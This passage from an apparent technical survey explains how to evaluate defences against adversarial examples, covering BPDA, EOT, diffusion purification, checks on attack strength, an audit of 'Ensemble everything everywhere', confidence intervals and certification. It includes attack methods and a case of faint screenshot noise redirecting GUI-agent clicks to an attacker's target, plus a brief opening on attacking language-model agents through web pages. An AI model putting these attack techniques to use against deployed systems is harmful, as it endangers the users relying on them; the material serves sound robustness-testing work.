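Athalye and colleagues deal with missing gradients by a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). At each step of the attack, BPDA keeps the real preprocessing t in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth function g, chosen to resemble t, in the backward pass. One step goes as follows:

1. Run the current input x through the real preprocessing and the network, and compute the loss.
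2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the network's input, t(x).
3. Carry this gradient back to the original input with the derivative of g.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step on x and repeat.

Many defences return an image close to the one they received. For these, g can simply be the identity function g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1, so the attack uses the gradient from the second step unchanged:

> ∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = t(x)

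In the rounding example, the classifier's gradient at 0.4 shows that a higher value would increase the loss, so BPDA raises the original input in steps of 0.02. The input moves to 0.44, which still rounds to 0.4, and then to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5 and changes the label.

The substitution belongs only in the backward pass. If g also replaces t in the forward pass, the attack searches for failures of a different pipeline. Athalye and colleagues found this completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. Even correctly applied, BPDA gives slightly wrong gradients, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

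The identity function can't approximate preprocessing that changes the form of the input. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Here g was a set of smooth ramps that rise where the encoding jumps. The designers' own attack had left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to 0%. When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% of an adversarially trained network without the encoding. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective, because the network had learned to resist only the designers' weaker attack.

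BPDA was just as effective against PixelDefend, which alters each image to make it more probable according to a generative model. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack and said that calculating gradients through the whole process was too difficult and computationally demanding. BPDA does not need those gradients, and it reduced accuracy to 9%. It was less effective against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with a similar one from an image generator, and succeeded on only 45% of images. Some of the generator's own images were adversarial examples. A perfect version of the defence would have left these unchanged and so failed to stop them, but the real version was imprecise enough to alter them.

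The method is easy to apply with *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a toolbox for robustness tests, where one line of code wraps a preprocessing function and replaces its backward pass with the identity. The method can also be used to check pipelines that do have gradients. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out that approximate gradients should not work better than the true ones unless something is masking the true ones. In that paper's own comparison, which covered only two photographs, the true gradients worked better.

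### EOT: averaging the gradient over random draws

Random preprocessing poses a different problem. Each run has a gradient, but it describes only the crop or resizing drawn on that run, and the next input will go through another. Expectation over transformation (EOT) aims at the average loss over all possible draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k samples:

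> ∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

At every step, the attacker draws k new transformations, computes the gradient through each one and the network, and uses the average gradient to update the input. Suppose three resizings are equally likely and the gradients for one pixel are +0.5, +0.2 and −0.4. Their average is +0.1, so the attacker should increase the pixel's value. An attacker who used a single draw would decrease it one time in three. If the random operation also lacks a usable gradient, as quilting does, the attacker uses BPDA for each draw and then averages.

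One of the ICLR defences enlarged a 299 × 299 image to a random size below 331 and placed it randomly in a 331 × 331 frame, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of these combinations and measured 32.8% accuracy. They ruled out an attack using many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to the fixed set. They used EOT with new random combinations at every step and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the image was misclassified ten times out of ten.

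Most of these defences could be broken with a weaker attack than EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated the attacks on five random defences with one draw per step. Against the transformations of Guo and colleagues, the earlier attack had used 1,000 steps of 30 draws each and succeeded every time. With one draw per step and a smaller step size, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time in 1,000 steps. Against random resizing and padding, it reached 100% success with 200 gradient computations, one per step, where the earlier attack had used 30,000.

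A long attack samples many transformations anyway. In the example with three resizings, two out of three steps move the pixel in the right direction, and the errors cancel over many small steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of these defences are not random enough to stop an ordinary attack that takes more and smaller steps. They found that EOT does help against defences with more randomness.

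### Why more randomness has a price

Adding more randomness makes the attack harder, but it also makes the network less accurate on ordinary inputs. Developers usually respond by training the network on randomly transformed images until it gives the same answer whichever transformation is applied. This property, called invariance, undermines the defence because the network then gives the same answers as it would without any random step.

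Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off for a simple case. Inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, spread around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier decides by the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. For σ = 1 and an attack budget of 0.5, their formulas give these figures:

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
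|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| The same, with a majority vote over very many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The theorem applies to the last column. The defence appears to help most when the classifier has not adapted to it. Adjusting the classifier's decision boundary restores some of the lost ordinary accuracy but removes some of the apparent gain in robustness. Voting over very many draws restores the rest of the accuracy and removes the rest of the gain.

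In the middle column, robust accuracy over all inputs is never higher with the defence than without it. The surviving share rises from 82.2% to 85.7% only because the random shift already causes errors on many of the inputs where an attack could have changed the answer. A tester who attacks only the inputs that a random pipeline gets right should therefore also report the pipeline's accuracy without an attack.

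A one-number classifier can't show how large the effect is for photographs. But in experiments with real image classifiers, Gao and colleagues also saw robustness drop when they fine-tuned a network on images processed by its own defence.

### Diffusion purification

Much recent work on preprocessing defences uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. A purifier such as DiffPure adds noise to the input to mask any adversarial change, then uses the diffusion model to turn the noisy image back into a clean one. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. These defences combine the features that made older ones hard to test, since the process is random, has many steps and takes a lot of computation to differentiate.

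Diffusion purification also weakens the simplest form of BPDA, which substitutes the identity for the preprocessing step in the backward pass. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how different purifiers alter unattacked images. Blurring and JPEG changed them little, so the identity is a fair substitute for those methods. Diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes that the identity did not approximate well. The same study found that purification rarely restores the original image. More often it smooths or redirects the adversarial change, so an image that looks clean may still carry the attack's effect.

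An attack with exact gradients has to differentiate through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2 GB diffusion model that needs up to 25 GB for five steps. Some methods avoid this storage. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes one that computes gradients through the whole process with memory use that does not grow with the number of steps. It argues that the approximations testers adopted to save memory weaken the attack and may account for some of the robustness they reported.

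Recent papers differ in how far they go:

- *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overstated the robustness of diffusion purifiers. It uses PGD with 200 steps, 20 random draws per step and exact gradients, or 4,000 gradient computations per image. For its comparison with adversarial training, however, it returns to AutoAttack, which may favour the purifier.
- *NADD* (2026) also averages over 20 draws, and uses exact gradients where its process is short enough (38 denoising steps). It reports robust accuracy on 512 images because of the cost, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points either way.
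- *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness and assumes that the attacker knows the random seed, which makes EOT unnecessary. But its attack still uses an approximate gradient. Running it for 200 steps instead of 20 helps against small errors in the direction, and much less against an error that is the same at every step.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows that a purifier can be vulnerable and that attacking it can take a lot of computation. The attack on a relatively weak purifier with nine denoising steps started with 64 correctly classified images. After 100 PGD steps, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. This successful attack took two days on two A100 graphics processors. Some of the misclassifications may not have been caused by the attack, because the purifier's output varies so much that the classifier sometimes mislabels an image it classified correctly on another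 run.

Diffusion purification may give some real protection, but too few exact attacks on the larger purifiers have been published to show how much. A score from BPDA with the identity, or from AutoAttack alone, is weak evidence of that protection. Athalye and colleagues would not count the extra computation an attack needs as robustness. They regard two defences as equally robust if attacks succeed equally often on both, even if an attack takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other.

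### Two tests from 2026 without adaptive attacks

Researchers still test simple preprocessing with attacks that ignore it, and the results vary widely. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, attacked two models that read a screenshot and an instruction and answer with the coordinates of a click. An attack that adds faint noise to the screenshot can move the click from a quantity field to the checkout button. The attack ran for 100 steps with a budget of 16/255. The researchers then compressed or blurred the altered screenshots before giving them to the models:

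| Model and preprocessing | Accuracy on ordinary screenshots | Click lands outside the right element | Click lands on the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

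The last two columns are attack success rates on tasks that the model got right without preprocessing. Some of the remaining "successes" are caused by the preprocessing rather than the attack. JPEG compression alone lowers OS-Atlas's accuracy by about five points, so it must make the model fail at least 6% of the tasks that it got right without compression.

Ran and Zhao call the test non-adaptive and write that it does not establish robustness against an attack that accounts for the preprocessing. Blurring is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, so gradients pass through it without any special method, and the identity approximation has worked on JPEG since 2018. An adaptive attack might therefore do much better than 20%.

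The other study reached nearly the opposite result. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested six defences, including blur, JPEG, rounding and resizing. They used two small networks designed for cameras and other cheap devices, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, and compared them with ResNet50. The attack, the single-step fast gradient sign method, again did not account for the defence. At the smallest perturbation size, the best defence corrected 52% of the successful attacks on ResNet50, 26% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. At larger sizes, it always corrected less than 9% on MobileNetV2. On unaltered images, the same preprocessing lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy by 8 to 45 points, or about 23 on average.

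On EfficientNetB0, the attack succeeded on all 500 images at the smallest budget, and the reported image quality was 4.56 decibels at every budget. That figure corresponds to a typical pixel difference of 59% of the full range, in images that should have looked unchanged. Mukta and colleagues attribute the constant figure to the network's internal rescaling and exclude it from their analysis of image quality. But a mistake in the scale of the attacked images could explain both the constant figure and the attack's complete success, and in that case no filter could have repaired the images. The smallest budget, 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, is also unrealistic. It is about an eighth of one level in an 8-bit image, and an ordinary image file could not store a change that small.

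MobileNetV2's results don't have the first problem, and they still show little recovery. The researchers attribute this to the way these small networks process channels separately before combining them, but that remains a guess because they tested only three networks and one attack.

The choice of attack may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Mukta and colleagues reason that the single-step attack is the weakest, so any stronger attack would make the defences look worse. This is right if the attacker accounts for the preprocessing, but doubtful otherwise, because an attack that fits the bare network very closely can depend on details that compression removes. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, a network with total variation minimisation scored 31% under the single-step attack and 41% under its iterative version, with both attacks changing the images by the same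 amount on average. With cropping and with quilting, the network scored lower under the iterative version. An attack's success against the bare network is therefore a poor predictor of its success after preprocessing.

### What remains against attackers who do not adapt

Some real attackers reuse adversarial images made for a public network, or run standard software without finding out what the target does to its inputs. Preprocessing can stop many of these attacks. In black-box tests, Guo and colleagues made adversarial images by attacking ResNet-50, then used them against a different network, Inception-v4, which had been trained on transformed images. With a combination of cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting, the defended network's accuracy was between 70% and 72% under four attacks, compared with 75% on unaltered images. Part of that protection came from using a different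 network.

Preprocessing protects a model only until an attacker looks for it, and Sitawarin and colleagues showed that finding it can take few queries. It also adds little protection to an already robust network. For example, Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend made an adversarially trained network no more robust.

Preprocessing might also help to detect attacks. Mukta and colleagues propose running the network on both the raw and the preprocessed image and rejecting the input if the two outputs differ too much. Their results give little support to this rule. Preprocessing changed the network's answers on many unaltered images, which the rule would then reject. For attacked images, they measured only how often preprocessing restored the right label, not how much the output changed. They acknowledge that the proposal still needs testing, and that an attacker who knew the rule could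 keep the two outputs similar.

Whether JPEG compression is worth the lost accuracy depends on how common such attacks are. For OS-Atlas, JPEG lowers accuracy by about 5 points on ordinary screenshots. On attacked ones, it raises accuracy from about 21% to 68%, counting only tasks the model could do without the attack. The gain outweighs the loss once roughly one screenshot in ten is under attack. For UGround, where JPEG lowers accuracy by less than a point, the threshold is about one in 64. These thresholds treat every wrong click as equally harmful. A developer who worries more about clicks chosen by an attacker would accept the loss at a lower rate of attack. The calculation also assumes that attackers never adapt. If they do, JPEG still lowers accuracy on ordinary screenshots, and the developer can measure how much of the benefit remains only by running a new attack designed to work through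 the compression.

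## Checking that the attack was strong enough and correctly built

An attack written for one particular pipeline is new software, and it can miss adversarial examples that exist, which makes the measured robustness too high. A bug can also let it exceed its perturbation budget, which makes the measured robustness too low, so the score is no longer an upper bound. In a dispute over a defence published in 2024, the designers' attack was too weak and their critics' attack exceeded the budget.

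### Checks on the attack's results

Carlini and colleagues list many checks, and a tester can begin by varying the perturbation budget. Accuracy under attack should never rise as the budget grows. With an unlimited budget, it should reach zero, because the attacker can swap the picture for one from another category. If it doesn't, the tester is applying the attack incorrectly.

Even a limited budget can reveal a faulty attack. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same plain grey. The classifier has to give it a single label, so on CIFAR-10, where the ten categories are equally common, it can be right about at most 10% of the images. Suppose PGD leaves 52% accuracy at 8/255, 47% at 32/255 and 46% at 128/255, which is just over 0.5. At 128/255 the attack has missed adversarial examples for at least 36% of the images, so its result at 8/255 is unreliable too.

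The tester should next double the number of steps. If accuracy falls, the original run was too short. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks at 8/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one published attack needed a million. Doubling the steps cannot detect a search stuck on a zero gradient, so the tester should also confirm that PGD succeeds more often than the single-step attack, try at least ten random starting points, and plot the loss at each step for a few images to see whether the attack is making progress.

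A black-box attack should not succeed on an image where a white-box attack fails, but comparing only average success rates can miss cases where it does. Suppose a white-box attack breaks 60 of 100 images and a black-box attack breaks 45, including 15 that the white-box attack missed. The gradients are probably misleading on those 15, and robust accuracy against both attacks combined is 25%, compared with 40% against the white-box attack alone.

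Carlini and colleagues suggest several attacks for this comparison. Some use only the predicted label, which makes them slow (over 100,000 queries per image is not unusual) but hard for a defence to block by accident. Others create adversarial examples on a similar network without the defence, then test them on the defended model. The simplest tries a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If it finds failures that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs improving.

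Attacks that don't use gradients tend to do badly on pipelines with random steps, so their failure there is weak evidence of robustness. The tester can fix the random draw and attack again. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it. The tester can also run the attack without the defence, because an attack that fails on the undefended network is unlikely to be a fair test of the defended one.

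Plotting the loss surface can show why a gradient attack struggles. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) computes the loss at x + αd₁ + βd₂ for a grid of values of α and β, where x is the image, d₁ is a direction that leads from x to an adversarial example, and d₂ is a random direction at right angles to d₁. The gradient is a good guide to where the loss rises if the surface is smooth, but on a jagged surface it describes the loss only very close to the current point. A smooth plot is weaker evidence that the gradient is reliable than a jagged plot is that it isn't, because the plot covers only two directions out of thousands.

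Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not pass them all. The checks are still worth running, even on a network with no unusual preprocessing. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites work from 2025 that found gradient masking in TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, at some batch sizes and learning rates.

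### Planting an adversarial example for the attack to find

A tester rarely knows which adversarial examples exist, so a failed attack is hard to interpret. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get around this by modifying the network so that every image tested certainly has one. They compare the procedure to a unit test, the programmer's practice of checking a piece of code on a problem with a known answer. For each image x, it works as follows:

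1. Draw random altered versions of x. Some lie well inside the budget and the others lie exactly at distance ε.
2. Run them all through the network without its last layer and record the values that come out.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points, including x itself, from the points at distance ε. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores have the same range as the original network's, because very large or very small scores can disable an attack.
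5. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from x.

Every point drawn at distance ε is now an adversarial example for x. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. Everything before the last layer stays the same, so preprocessing that blocks gradients in the real pipeline blocks them in the test too, as long as the tester alters the images before preprocessing.

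The score means little if the planted examples are easy to find by chance. The researchers therefore also try random changes, about as many as the attack makes queries, and expect the attack to do much better. They can make the test harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted points. They advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If no version gives a near-perfect score, the attack has failed the test.

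Harder versions of the test reveal differences between attacks that easier versions don't show. One defence had a robust accuracy of 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test became harder, the test scores of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11. The remaining two had not been broken before:

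- The attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04. Its code had left the batch normalisation layers (which rescale values inside the network) in training mode, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0 and the robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.
- A defence by Yang and colleagues rejects inputs that look adversarial. The original attack ignored this detector, and robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12% when the new attack also tried to avoid detection.

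Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. In the first, the attack has to find planted examples that the detector accepts. In the second, it has to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first version if the detector rarely reacts to the modified problem, but it is unlikely to pass both. The original attack on Yang and colleagues' defence scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions.

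Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label rather than the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test cannot expose this bug because the modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. The test was too easy for the other evaluation, where random changes alone succeeded more than 75% of the time.

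An attack can also fail the test and still be good enough to refute a claim of robustness. Four of the improved attacks scored below 0.95 even though they greatly reduced the defences' robust accuracy. The failures they found are real, and the low scores only suggest that a better attack would find more.

### An audit of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence inspired by the small involuntary movements of the eye. The defence converts a 32 × 32 pixel image into versions 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarges them back to 32 × 32 and stacks them, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of three. It adds random noise to each version before and after enlarging it, shifts the versions by up to 3 pixels, and makes small random changes to contrast and colour.

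The network then makes a prediction from each of several layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each category's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that category's scores. In the released code, a category's final score is its third-highest value across the layers. This prevents a single layer's high score for a wrong category from determining the answer.

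Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. A little adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, which would have set records on both datasets. They also showed that attacks on their model produced changes people could recognise as features of the target category, and proposed that models with this property tend to be robust.

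AutoAttack's standard settings are unreliable on pipelines with random steps, so there was already reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the released code and measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Their audit starts from this figure instead of 72% because they did not have the larger models behind the paper's higher results.

The loss surface was full of spikes. It became much smoother when they fixed the random preprocessing, though a false low point remained, and averaging the loss over many random draws also removed most of the spikes. In the unit test, the original attack found the planted examples only 60% of the time. Both results suggested that a better attack would lower the score, and the researchers built one in stages:

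| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Separate APGD attack, strongest version | 13.8% | 15.9% |
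| Best of the PGD and APGD attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Ordinary PGD was already more effective than AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues think that running PGD for 500 steps helped against the random preprocessing, as longer attacks did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The next stage produced the largest drop on CIFAR-10. The researchers replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked this simpler network and then ran the altered images through the full defence. These images fooled the full defence more often than images computed against it directly. Most of them should have failed if CrossMax gave real protection, so the result shows that CrossMax had mainly made adversarial examples harder to find. This is probably because each category's final score depends mostly on one layer, and which layer that is changes as the attacker alters the image.

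EOT seems to add only three to five points, but each stage's apparent contribution depends on the order of the stages. The last stage of the PGD attack also raised the number of random draws to as many as 100 per step, so some of that stage's gain came from EOT.

Other members of the team ran the APGD attack in a separate evaluation. Its strongest version started with three times the permitted budget, dropped to twice the budget, and used the permitted budget for the last 40% of the steps. The larger early budgets make promising directions easier to find, and the attack is still valid because the final image stays within 8/255 of the original. The two attacks' results were within 2.5 points of each other, which makes it less likely that either depends on one group's settings.

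Zhang and colleagues compare AutoAttack's 52% success rate on CIFAR-100 with more than 85% for their own attack. Both figures include the images that the defence mislabelled without any attack, about 36% of the total. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points and the new attack by about 50, so the relative difference between them is larger than the success rates suggest.

The remaining 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below the 44% that a model trained with standard adversarial training from 2018 keeps under AutoAttack. The recognisable changes were poor evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net, an earlier defence that also produced interpretable changes but had little robustness.

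### The critics' first attack exceeded the budget

The figures above come from a corrected report. In the original version, from November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr claimed a robust accuracy near zero. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, could not reproduce this with his own attack, which tracked the size of every change. He then found the reason in the critics' code. Zhang agreed by email on 10 December, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later.

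*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traces the bug to how the attack restarted. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, and each round kept its changes within 8/255 of its starting image. But from the second round on, each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. A pixel value of 100 could therefore rise to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. Fort measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four.

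Twenty rounds allow a change of up to 160/255. Sixteen are enough to turn any picture grey, so a result near zero was no evidence about robustness at 8/255.

Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 when the attack respects the limit. This is consistent with the 13.6% in the corrected report, because he tested a stronger version of the defence, which combines predictions from all 54 layers, and his attack may have been weaker. In the corrected report, the critics credit him with finding the bug but still say the defence's robustness was overclaimed. The lower scores they measured after the correction support this claim, at least for the version they could test.

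Fort also questions whether every successful attack within 8/255 is a real failure. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of categories. Most people, like the model, saw a road in the altered picture of a house and a mountain in the altered picture of the sea. Two small pictures and a limited choice of answers are weak evidence, but they illustrate the earlier doubt about whether a picture always keeps its true category within the budget.

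To prevent such bugs, Zhang and colleagues now use two separate programs. One runs the attack and saves the altered images to disk. The other loads them and tests them against the original defence and data, without using any of the attack's code. A careful version of the second program would:

- take the original images from the dataset and never from the attack's output;
- measure the largest difference between each altered image and its original;
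- confirm that all pixel values are valid;
- run the unmodified pipeline, several times if it has random steps;
- count a success only if the image passes all these checks and the label is wrong.

Comparing the altered images with their originals would have caught the bug at once, because one of Fort's examples had been changed by 83/255. This comparison cannot show that the attack missed something, so the tester still needs the unit test and the other checks on the attack's strength.

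### Sampling error

Even a strong and correctly built attack gives a score for one sample of images. If the attack leaves a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly classified, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the score on similar images is

> p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Zhang and colleagues tested 100 images. At a score of 11%, the formula gives a margin of ±6 points, so accuracy on the whole test set under the same attack could be from 5% to 17%. For the 62% under AutoAttack, the margin is ±9.5 points. The fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but the difference between 11.3% and 10.9% is too small to show which attack is better in general.

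Their report gives ±2.4 points for the final CIFAR-10 score. This is the standard deviation over ten runs on the same 100 images, and it reflects the random steps in the defence and the attack. Repeating the test on the same images, however often, does not show how the score would change on other images.

The margin of error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With the 5,000 images in RobustBench's ImageNet test, it is about ±1.4 points at a score of 50%. A margin of ±2 points requires about 2,400 images, and halving that margin would require four times as many.

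The formula does not work when the attack never succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true success rate is q, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 200 trials, this chance stays above 5% as long as q is below about 1.5%, so 200 failures in a row do not rule out a success rate near 1.5%. For n trials, this limit is about 3/n.

The trials have to be independent. Ten restarts on each of 20 images make 200 runs, but if one run fails on an image, the others are likely to fail too. So for a claim about new images, the tester has only 20 trials, and the limit is about 14%.

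None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that a stronger attack would lower the score. Testing a million images with AutoAttack would have given "Ensemble everything everywhere" a very precise score that was still about 50 points too high.

### Certification as a lower bound

Certification gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. A certificate proves that no change within the budget alters the model's label for a particular image. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, emphasises that such a proof covers every input in the stated set, which no test score can do.

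Suppose a tester has 100 images. The network mislabels 44 of them, either unmodified or under attack, and a verification program proves that 31 others are safe. The remaining 25 could be safe or vulnerable, so the true robust accuracy on these images lies between 31% and 56%. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a better verifier could raise the lower bound.

Many verifiers calculate a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. Each range must include every value that can occur, and it usually includes some that cannot. For example, suppose two units in a toy network both copy the input x, and the output is the first unit minus the second, which is always zero. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a simple verifier that treats the units separately calculates an output range of −0.2 to 0.2. If the label is correct whenever the output is above −0.1, then it is correct for every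 x in that interval, but the verifier cannot prove this.

The verifier can split the input range into smaller pieces and try again. With four pieces, each 0.05 wide, the output lies between −0.05 and 0.05 on every piece, and the proof succeeds. The survey names α,β-CROWN as the leading example of a tool that combines bounds with splitting, though the tool's bounds are tighter than the simple ranges used here.

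Splitting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image just once would produce 2^3,072 pieces, so a verifier has to choose its splits carefully. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) explains that the ranges also become less accurate in large networks with many inputs, which leaves more images undecided. Layers that keep the largest of several values are typically too complicated for verification tools, according to *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024).

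A certificate applies only to the image it was computed for. Carlini and colleagues regard this as a key limitation, because developers care about unseen images. Extending certified accuracy to new images requires the same confidence intervals as accuracy under attack.

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. It classifies many copies of the input with different random noise and returns the most common label. Small changes to the input shift the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so they cannot change the vote much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived a guarantee from this in 2019. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half, the answer cannot change as long as

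> ‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. Because p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee is probabilistic. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, up to 0.3% of all possible copies could still receive a different one, according to the approximation from the previous section, so p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. For σ = 0.25, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69.

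The guarantee covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but not an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, whose changes can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. It applies only to the smoothed system, which takes a vote over 1,000 runs of the network to give one answer, so it doesn't hold if a developer ships the network without the voting.

### Preprocessing in a formal proof

Verifiers usually analyse only the network, but users care about inputs in their original units. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *The CAISAR Platform*, using ACAS Xu, a standard set of problems about networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The requirements refer to distances and speeds, but the published verification files contain normalised numbers. Their verification platform, CAISAR, adds the normalisation to the network automatically, so the proof covers the original quantities.

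Even this fixed normalisation caused problems for the verifiers. Of ten properties, PyRAT reached an answer for six without the normalisation and for two with it. Another verifier, nnenum, crashed on three. The Python version of a third, Marabou, reported counterexamples to three properties that should hold. Talluri cites a separate benchmark that found bugs in three established verifiers, so a certificate also depends on software that needs testing. A counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network, while a claimed proof is safer if two independent verifiers agree on it.

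Some of these difficulties come from the way CAISAR writes the normalisation, as many small operations on single numbers. Alberti and colleagues acknowledge the extra cost. When the first layer multiplies all its inputs by weights W and adds b, a developer can absorb the normalisation into it:

> W · (x − μ)/σ + b = (W/σ) · x + (b − W · μ/σ).

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with different numbers, so the verifier has no additional operations to handle. (If the first layer pads the edges of a normalised image with zeros, the edges need separate treatment.)

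This rearrangement is impossible when the preprocessing computes μ and σ from the input, as in the CERN pipeline. Fink and colleagues could export their whole pipeline in a standard format, but a verifier also needs a way to bound the variance, the square root and the division.

Bounding each part of the normalisation separately gives a range that is much too wide. If the earlier readings of 2, 4 and 6 can each move by up to 0.1, the third reading minus the mean lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Separate bounds on the standard deviation run from 1.47 to 1.80. Dividing the first range by the second puts the normalised value between 1.00 and 1.50. But the three readings cannot produce all these combinations, and the true range is only 1.18 to 1.26, about a sixth as wide. The network's layers start from the wider range, so many labels that are safe cannot be proved safe.

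A tester can choose ranges wide enough to contain every possible preprocessed input and verify the network alone on those ranges. A successful proof then holds for the whole pipeline. The ranges also contain inputs that preprocessing can't produce. These cause false failures in an attack, but they only make a proof harder to find. Randomised smoothing is another option, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what happens after the noise is added. The developer has to add the noise to the original signal, before normalisation, and run the entire pipeline on every noisy copy.

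## Testing language models and agents

For an image classifier, one number specifies much of the threat model, so all tests at 8/255 under ℓ∞ allow the same set of changes. Text has no agreed equivalent. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. An attacker who controls a web page can write anything on it, so the altered page doesn't have to resemble the original.

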